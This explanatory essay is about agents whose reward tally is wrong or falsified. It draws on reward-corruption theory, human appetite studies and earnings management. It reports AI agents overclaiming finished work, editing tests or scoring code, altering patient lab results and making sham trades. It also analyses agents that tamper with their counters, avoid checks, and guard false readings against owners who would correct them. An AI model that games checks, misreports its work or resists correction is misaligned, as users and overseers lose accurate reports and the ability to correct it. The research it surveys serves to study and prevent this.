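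A robot whose tally is the sum of its observed rewards can reach a target of 10 by standing in the shower for ten steps. A maximizer that finds the shower stays there forever. The robot with a target may never find the shower, because it may reach the target through ordinary cleaning first, but it has no reason to leave the shower if it starts there.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can be sure of doing well if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

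The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function reverses this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the second. Let M and m be the most and the least that any agent could collect in the first world. The most anyone could collect in the second is then t − m. The agent's regrets are

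M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the largest regret possible in the first world, so the result follows from taking the first world to be the one where M − m is greatest.

The robot therefore can't tell from its observed rewards alone whether the shower or some other activity, such as baking cakes, is the one with the false reward. It needs further assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt.

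Even this doesn't protect an agent that treats its observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones. Suppose six states show rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and two of them may be corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best, say the one that shows 1. It would have seen the same rewards if that state were really worth 1/6 and the state that shows 1/6 were really worth 1. Then it would get 5/6 less at every step than it could have. With a hundred such states, the loss per step can be 0.99.

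This is a worst case, and the agent may still do well on average if its beliefs about likely errors are accurate. The same applies to the agent that averaged over possible tallies.

### Asking in the kitchen

An agent does much better if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. For example, the shower robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the agent can take a majority vote. At most q observations are wrong, so out of 2q + 1, at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other.

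For example, suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes from both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees each state's reward only while it is in that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, both states could still be worth 0, or both could be worth 1.

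Everitt and colleagues consider several sources of such information. A person could carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the lab, or the agent could learn from stories, which can describe any state and be told almost anywhere. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mostly gives information about nearby states. They expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest.

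A robot can check its tally of apples in the same way. If its counter reads 7 but the receipts and the kitchen scales both indicate 10, and at most one of the three is wrong, the robot has 10 apples. If it had only two counts and they disagreed, it couldn't tell which was right. A majority vote also fails if several sources share the same fault.

The proofs assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if this information is also corrupt, so their results don't cover the state errors that disrupt rescaling.

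One proposal for when cross-checking isn't possible is a version of the quantilizer that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. This agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state.

They also tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was about 0.01. The randomizing agent's true average was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. With one good tile, it was between 0.05 and 0.38, below the 0.45 the agent would have averaged by tossing a coin between the good tile and the corrupt one.

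### A second lunch

Animals and people also have to judge how much they have consumed, and their bodies give them several signals. Researchers have studied what happens when one of these signals is missing or misleading.

In "sham feeding", liquid food drains out of an animal's stomach through a tube as the animal drinks. Rats at first drink about as much as usual, and they drink more only in later tests, according to *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*. This suggests that they initially rely on what they have learned about the food, somewhat like an agent that relies on its model, and then adjust when the expected effects don't follow.

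*The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reviews similar experiments with water, which had a more dramatic result. Animals whose water drained away drank far more than they needed, and many continued until they seemed exhausted. Putting water directly into the intestine as well reduced their drinking but didn't stop it completely. Air or an inflated balloon in the stomach also reduced drinking, so the stomach's signal can also be too high.

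The tally can also be wrong because of memory failure. Rozin and colleagues (1998), in *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?*, studied two patients with severe amnesia who remembered almost nothing that had happened more than a minute earlier. On three occasions, the researchers offered each patient a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both patients readily ate it every time, while the study's two controls refused it. The patients usually began a third lunch after a similar interval. According to The New Daily's *why some people just keep eating* (2023), one of them, R.H., ate much of a third lunch and announced 20 minutes later that he would go for a walk and get "a good meal".

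This looks like a tally that resets to zero, but Henry Molaison (H.M.), who lost his ability to form new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy, doesn't quite fit that description. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (Stevenson and Boutelle, 2024) reports that he too ate a second main meal soon after the first, leaving only the salad. But he never complained of hunger when tests ran past mealtimes. Over six days, he rated himself at about 50 on a scale from very hungry to very full, both before and after meals, while all eight people in a comparison group felt fuller after eating. H.M. seems to have lost most of his sense of the gap, so he ate when someone offered him food but didn't go looking for it.

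Amnesia doesn't remove every signal that a person has eaten. *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* reports that such patients still like a food less just after eating it, even though they don't remember eating it. Few of these patients have been studied, and many had damage to other parts of the brain, so memory loss alone may not explain their overeating.

An experiment with healthy people avoids this problem. In *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues (2012) served soup to 100 volunteers in a bowl that a hidden pump could fill or drain during the meal. Half of the volunteers saw 300 ml of soup and half saw 500 ml. Within each half, 25 people ate 300 ml and 25 ate 500 ml. Those who saw 500 ml but ate 300 ml therefore had a mental tally about 200 ml too high.

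Right after the meal, the volunteers' hunger depended on how much they had eaten. Two and three hours later, it depended on how much they had seen, and those who had seen the larger portion were less hungry. Ratings of fullness showed no such effect. The volunteers weren't allowed to eat during those hours, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would have eaten less. According to *Cognitive Control of Eating*, other research found that people ate fewer afternoon snacks after recalling that day's lunch, but recalling the previous day's lunch made no difference.

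Over longer periods, the hormone leptin acts as a tally of stored energy. Fat tissue releases it into the blood, and the brain responds by reducing appetite. A few people can't produce working leptin because of a genetic mutation, so their brains respond as if their energy stores were empty, however much fat they carry. *When Leptin Is Not There* (Salum, Rolando et al., 2021) reviewed 67 known cases and found overeating in nearly all of them. The first two were cousins, one weighing 86 kg at age eight and the other 29 kg at age two.

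*Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction* (Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues, 2002) describes three such children who had received daily leptin injections for up to four years. To measure appetite, the researchers offered each child a large meal after an overnight fast and secretly weighed the leftovers. Before treatment, one child had eaten an entire 1,670-kilocalorie test meal, so the researchers switched to one of 4,400 kilocalories. The treatment reduced the children's appetite and body fat, and the effect lasted.

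According to *Management of Childhood Obesity*, weight-loss programs and psychotherapy haven't helped people with this condition, but replacing the hormone does help. In *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, one sister's reported intake fell from 1,387 to 1,016 kilocalories after twelve months of treatment, and the other's fell from 1,579 to 1,228. These drops of 27 and 22 percent come from only two patients, but they are in the same direction as the results in children. The treatment corrects the signal the brain receives about the body's energy stores, and the person then eats less without having to aim for less.

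## Would the agent falsify its own tally?

A robot that is supposed to pick ten apples and has picked four can close the gap by picking six more or by changing its counter from 4 to 10. The second is tampering, because it changes the tally without changing the number of apples picked. Tampering achieves the robot's goal if that goal is a counter reading of 10, but not if it is ten picked apples.

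Training could produce either robot, because in ordinary work the counter and the apples go up together. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward whenever people are satisfied. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear that gets fish for obeying its trainer. Once the bear realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, it is unlikely to care what the trainer wants.

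### Judging plans by the current goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a reward. An agent can change the rule that calculates the reward or the information that the rule receives. For an agent with a target, the target is part of the rule and the tally is part of the information.

| Plan | Target afterward | Counter afterward | Apples afterward |
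|---|---|---|---|
| Pick six more apples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower the target to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Change the counter to 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

All three plans close the gap between the counter and the target, but only one produces ten apples.

To remove the incentive to change the rule, designers can make the agent judge every plan by the rule it has now. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the expected value of

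Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the rule in force at that time. It can increase this sum by changing later rules. Everitt and colleagues, who credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, consider agents that at time k maximize Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so that the current rule applies to all future states. By its current target of 10, a robot that lowers its target to 4 ends up six apples short, so it has no reason to do so.

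Such a robot may still resist other people's attempts to change its target. Suppose it wants exactly 10 apples and its owner is about to raise the target to 15. If the robot takes into account that it will later pursue the new target, it has a reason to keep the owner away. If it plans as though it will always pursue the current target, it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but is initially rewarded for collecting rocks. A user corrects the reward rule if the agent walks past them. An agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores it walks past the user and ends up collecting diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes the rule so that it gets rewards for both.

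None of this stops the robot from changing its counter, because that leaves the target unchanged. To address this, Everitt and colleagues follow Bill Hibbard in basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it currently observes. A robot that has just changed its counter from 4 to 10 should still believe that it has four apples. This works only if the agent sometimes gets evidence of how many apples there really are and the reward rule interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

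Even a robot that values apples can have a reason to falsify its tally if someone else acts on that tally. Suppose the owner switches the robot off at noon if its tally is below five. A robot with four apples at noon can go on to collect ten only if it adds a false apple to the tally.

The agent may also want to falsify its tally to influence its own later choices. Sally, the game-show contestant, wants an average of 9 paperclips but will take the first offer of 9 if she wins the coin toss. If she writes −1 on her tally beforehand, an offer of 9 seems to bring her total to 8, so she refuses it and gets 10. Her true average is then 9, and she hasn't had to become a maximizer.

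### When the edit is cheaper than the work

Suppose the robot values only the reading. It needs c minutes to pick an apple and k minutes to change the counter. If it is g apples short of its target, tampering is the cheaper option when

k < c × g.

If collecting an apple takes 3 minutes and editing the counter takes 12, the robot edits the counter whenever it is more than four apples short. It does so immediately if its basket is empty, but if it already has seven apples, it collects the rest.

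The edit may also fail, for example because the owner notices. Let r be the probability of failure and V the value of reaching the target, measured in minutes of work. If a failed edit leaves the robot with nothing, its expected value from tampering is (1 − r)V − k, compared with V − cg from honest work. So it tampers when

c × g > k + r × V.

If V is 60 minutes, a 10 percent risk of failure raises the limit from four missing apples to six. With a 30 percent risk, the robot would have to be more than ten apples short, which can't happen with a target of ten.

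Honest work can fail too. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and the robot cares only about its chance of showing a reading of 10. The robot then tampers when 1 − r, the chance that tampering works, is greater than p. Raising the target lowers p. If the target is impossible, p is zero, and even an edit that will probably fail has a better chance than any honest plan.

A more capable robot picks apples faster but also needs less time to change its counter, so whether tampering becomes more attractive depends on which time falls more. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper.

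A target does weaken the incentive to tamper, because the agent gains nothing from raising the counter past it. An agent that wants the highest possible reading gains from tampering whenever there is a higher number to write. Everitt and colleagues note a similar exception in their analysis, where an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward rule if the rule already gives every state the maximum reward.

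Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated the maximizer's incentive with a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent control what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts their argument that a reinforcement learning agent would use the box, because it provides a constant reward of 1 and the agent averages less without it. Suppose the agent averages 0.7 without the box. If it is content with an average of at least 0.6, it doesn't need the box, though it could still use it. If it wants an average of exactly 0.6, using the box all the time would make it overshoot.

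### Guarding the false reading

After falsifying its tally, the agent might stop acting. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes it appear to have reached its destination and stops driving.

But if the owner counts the apples, the count will confirm an honest tally and expose an edited one, so an agent that has tampered has a reason to work against the people who could correct it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the owner will correct the counter before the end of the day, and the robot could prevent this by locking the shed. With V at 60 minutes, the robot should be willing to spend up to 12 minutes on the lock.

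In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in a simulated economy where language-model agents ran coffee firms. Two agents with a net-income target sold each other small amounts of coffee at about 1,700 times its cost. Each counted its sale as profit and kept its purchase on the books at the inflated price. One later turned down real orders for roasted coffee because filling them would have used up the overpriced stock.

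How far the agent goes to guard its tally depends on its rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) mentions the worry that a highly intelligent agent would switch to a trivially achievable goal and then strive only to survive. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

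That conclusion fits an agent that keeps trying to make its reward more certain, as a capped-utility agent does. A satisficer that requires only a 95 percent chance of keeping its reading can stop guarding that reading once the risk of a correction is below 5 percent. An agent with a deadline also stops guarding its reading when the deadline passes, just as it stops recounting paperclips.

### Refusing to look

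An agent can also keep a favorable estimate by avoiding information. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it has made ten paperclips and a 10 percent chance that it has made none. Its expected total is 9, which meets its target of 9. If it checks and finds none, its expected total drops to 0.

In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considers an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold. Once it reaches the threshold, he writes, it "will simply blind itself or turn itself off", because its estimate can't fall if it receives no more information.

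The reason is that an agent with consistent beliefs can't expect a check to change its estimate in a particular direction. If a check has two possible results, with probabilities q and 1 − q, and the expected total afterward would be m₁ or m₂, then the current expected total is

m = q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₂.

If one result of a check would raise the agent's estimate, the other must lower it. An agent exactly at its threshold therefore can't risk any check that might change its estimate. An agent above its threshold can allow checks whose worst result would still leave it above the threshold. Neither agent needs to avoid a check if it could make up any shortfall it found, because then m₁ and m₂ would both include the clips it could still make.

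An agent that recounts its clips forever can correct the errors it finds, unlike an agent that refuses to check its tally.

Agents that want their estimate to stay within a range have a similar incentive. In a comment on *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants its belief in some claim to be between 40 and 60 percent, when a video would settle the matter. If its belief is already in that range, it shouldn't watch. If its belief is 30 percent, watching would move it to 0 or 100, but a vague account from an unreliable witness might move it to 50. The account could have a 20 percent chance of moving the belief to 50 percent and an 80 percent chance of moving it to 25, since 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30. No witness could give the agent more than a 75 percent chance of reaching the range, because its possible later beliefs must average 30 percent, and a 75 percent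 chance of ending at 40 already contributes all 30.

Another reader suggests that such an agent might set things up so that shutting down gives it the right expected utility, then shut down. The reader adds that this could be useful if people want an agent that limits itself. That seems true of a paperclip machine, but a robot that monitors a patient would do harm if it stopped monitoring once the patient's prospects looked good enough.

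### People who fall just short

People misreport their results too. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 laboratory participants make words from sets of seven letters. Some had a specific goal and others only had to do their best. Those who missed their goal were more likely to cheat than those who were doing their best, especially if they fell just short, and this was true whether or not there was money for reaching the goal.

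The apple-picking robot does the opposite, tampering when it is far from its target and working honestly when it is close. Its edit has the same downside whatever number it writes, and it can always go back to work. In a word game, honest work is no longer possible once the round ends, and a bigger lie is probably harder to tell. If reaching the goal is worth 5 units to a player and each invented word carries 2 units of guilt or risk, the player will invent one or two words but not three. So the incentive to cheat is strongest near the target if the downside grows with the size of the lie, and far from it if the downside is fixed.

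Company accounts show a pattern that might have the same cause. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few companies with small losses or small decreases in earnings, and unusually many with small profits or small increases. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies that would have had a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit, and that 8 to 12 percent of those that would have had a small decrease managed theirs to report an increase.

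Other researchers disputed the cause of the gap. In 2003, Patricia Dechow and colleagues couldn't confirm that it came mainly from companies adjusting their accounts. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence that companies with small profits had instead changed how they operated, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward. A company that does this has really made the sales, so its tally is correct, though it may have given up later profits to reach its target.

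Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that the gap could come from how researchers process the data. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide earnings by market value. A 1-cent profit on a $10 share is 0.1 percent, while a 1-cent loss on a $2 share is 0.5 percent. If companies that lose money tend to have lower share prices, the division moves small losses away from zero and creates a gap that no manager caused. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that neither the division nor the selection of companies explained the gap.

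*Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (2021), a replication with companies from around the world, found that even firms that didn't seem to manage their earnings avoided reporting decreases. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of falsified accounts than it first appears, though it suggests companies care which side of zero they are on.

Managers can also change what counts as success without altering the number. Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia argued in 2012 that people who want to think well of themselves may respond to a poor result by deciding that a different goal mattered more, or by comparing themselves with someone who did worse. A manager who does this sees no shortfall and so never starts the search for a remedy that Cyert and March described. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, gives the related example of college administrators who reached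 a target pass rate by leaving out students with low scores.

### AI agents that misstate their progress

Several recent studies found that AI agents often report more progress than they have made. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, they claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. The table gives the figures for some of the models.

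| Model | Runs in which it opened every file | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 percent | 59 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 percent | 75 percent |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 percent | 76 percent |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 percent | 95 percent |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 percent | 96 percent |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The agents' own records showed which files they had opened, so they falsified the user's tally rather than their own. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent, and some of these reports may be careless rather than strategic.

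Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. Of 339 separately collected claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69 percent overstated how well the task had gone. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, 10.3 percent of the complaints were about agents misreporting their own actions.

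Agents also alter the measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases of reward hacking in 2026 that looked premeditated.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the ineligible patients' lab results were probably errors, and changed them. Across all tasks, which also included other kinds of misconduct, the rate of serious violations ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8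 percent for Grok-4.20. Softer wording didn't reliably reduce violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17.5 percent of runs when it was told to achieve the result and in 25 percent when it was told only that the result was desirable.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models the role of a salesperson who is short of the quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. This task was among those with the most cheating. Explicitly telling models not to record invalid sales reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero. Such instructions worked less well in programming tasks, and they require the designer to anticipate how the agent might cheat.

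*CoffeeBench* gives some evidence that a target can make an agent more likely to falsify its tally. When agents only had to maximize net income, Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct. When GPT-6 Astra and a rival firm each had a revenue target that no model had reached without such pressure, they often inflated their revenue with sham trades. But the agents with targets were also told that they would be replaced if they missed them and that all other measures were irrelevant, and the accounting rules for the maximizing agents made most sham trades unprofitable. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. Adding one sentence that prohibited fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

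### When someone else changes the tally

Each firm could raise its own revenue through sham trades only if the other agreed to buy. GPT-6 Astra found a willing partner in all three runs with another copy of itself, but in none of the three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Whether an agent's tally stays accurate can therefore depend on which other agents are able to change it.

Outsiders can control how much an agent does by changing its tally. Suppose the garden robot should pump 10 liters, and a neighbor adds 10 to its meter before it starts. The robot pumps nothing and the garden stays dry. If the neighbor instead resets the meter to zero after 9 liters, the robot pumps 19 liters in total and the benefit falls from 100 to 19. A second reset after another 9 liters brings the total to 28 and the benefit to −224. These changes to the meter would not affect a maximizer with linear utility.

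The robot's owner can use the same mechanism as an off switch by setting the tally to the target. How the robot responds depends on what it values and what it knows.

| Robot | Someone raises the tally to the target | Someone resets the tally to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Values the reading | Stops, and has a reason to protect the new reading | Works or tampers to get the reading back |
| Values the liters and doesn't notice the change | Stops too early | Pumps too much |
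| Values the liters and knows about the change | Carries on to 10 liters | Stops at 10 liters |

A robot that values the liters and checks its meter carefully is the hardest to manipulate, but for the same reason its owner can't stop it just by changing the number and needs a separate off switch.

A robot that values the counter's reading is also easy to bribe. If it is six apples short and picking them would take 18 minutes, anyone who can add six to its counter can get up to 18 minutes of other work from it in return, or up to 12 if the robot could edit the counter itself in 12 minutes. A robot that has reached its target has no use for the offer, but someone who can also lower the counter can first subtract six, then demand work in return for restoring them.

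For language-model agents, the tally is often a written record of what they have done. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that resumes a task in a new session depends on such records. Anyone who can edit the record, including another agent on the same task, can make the resuming agent stop early by marking unfinished work as done, or repeat finished work by deleting its entry.
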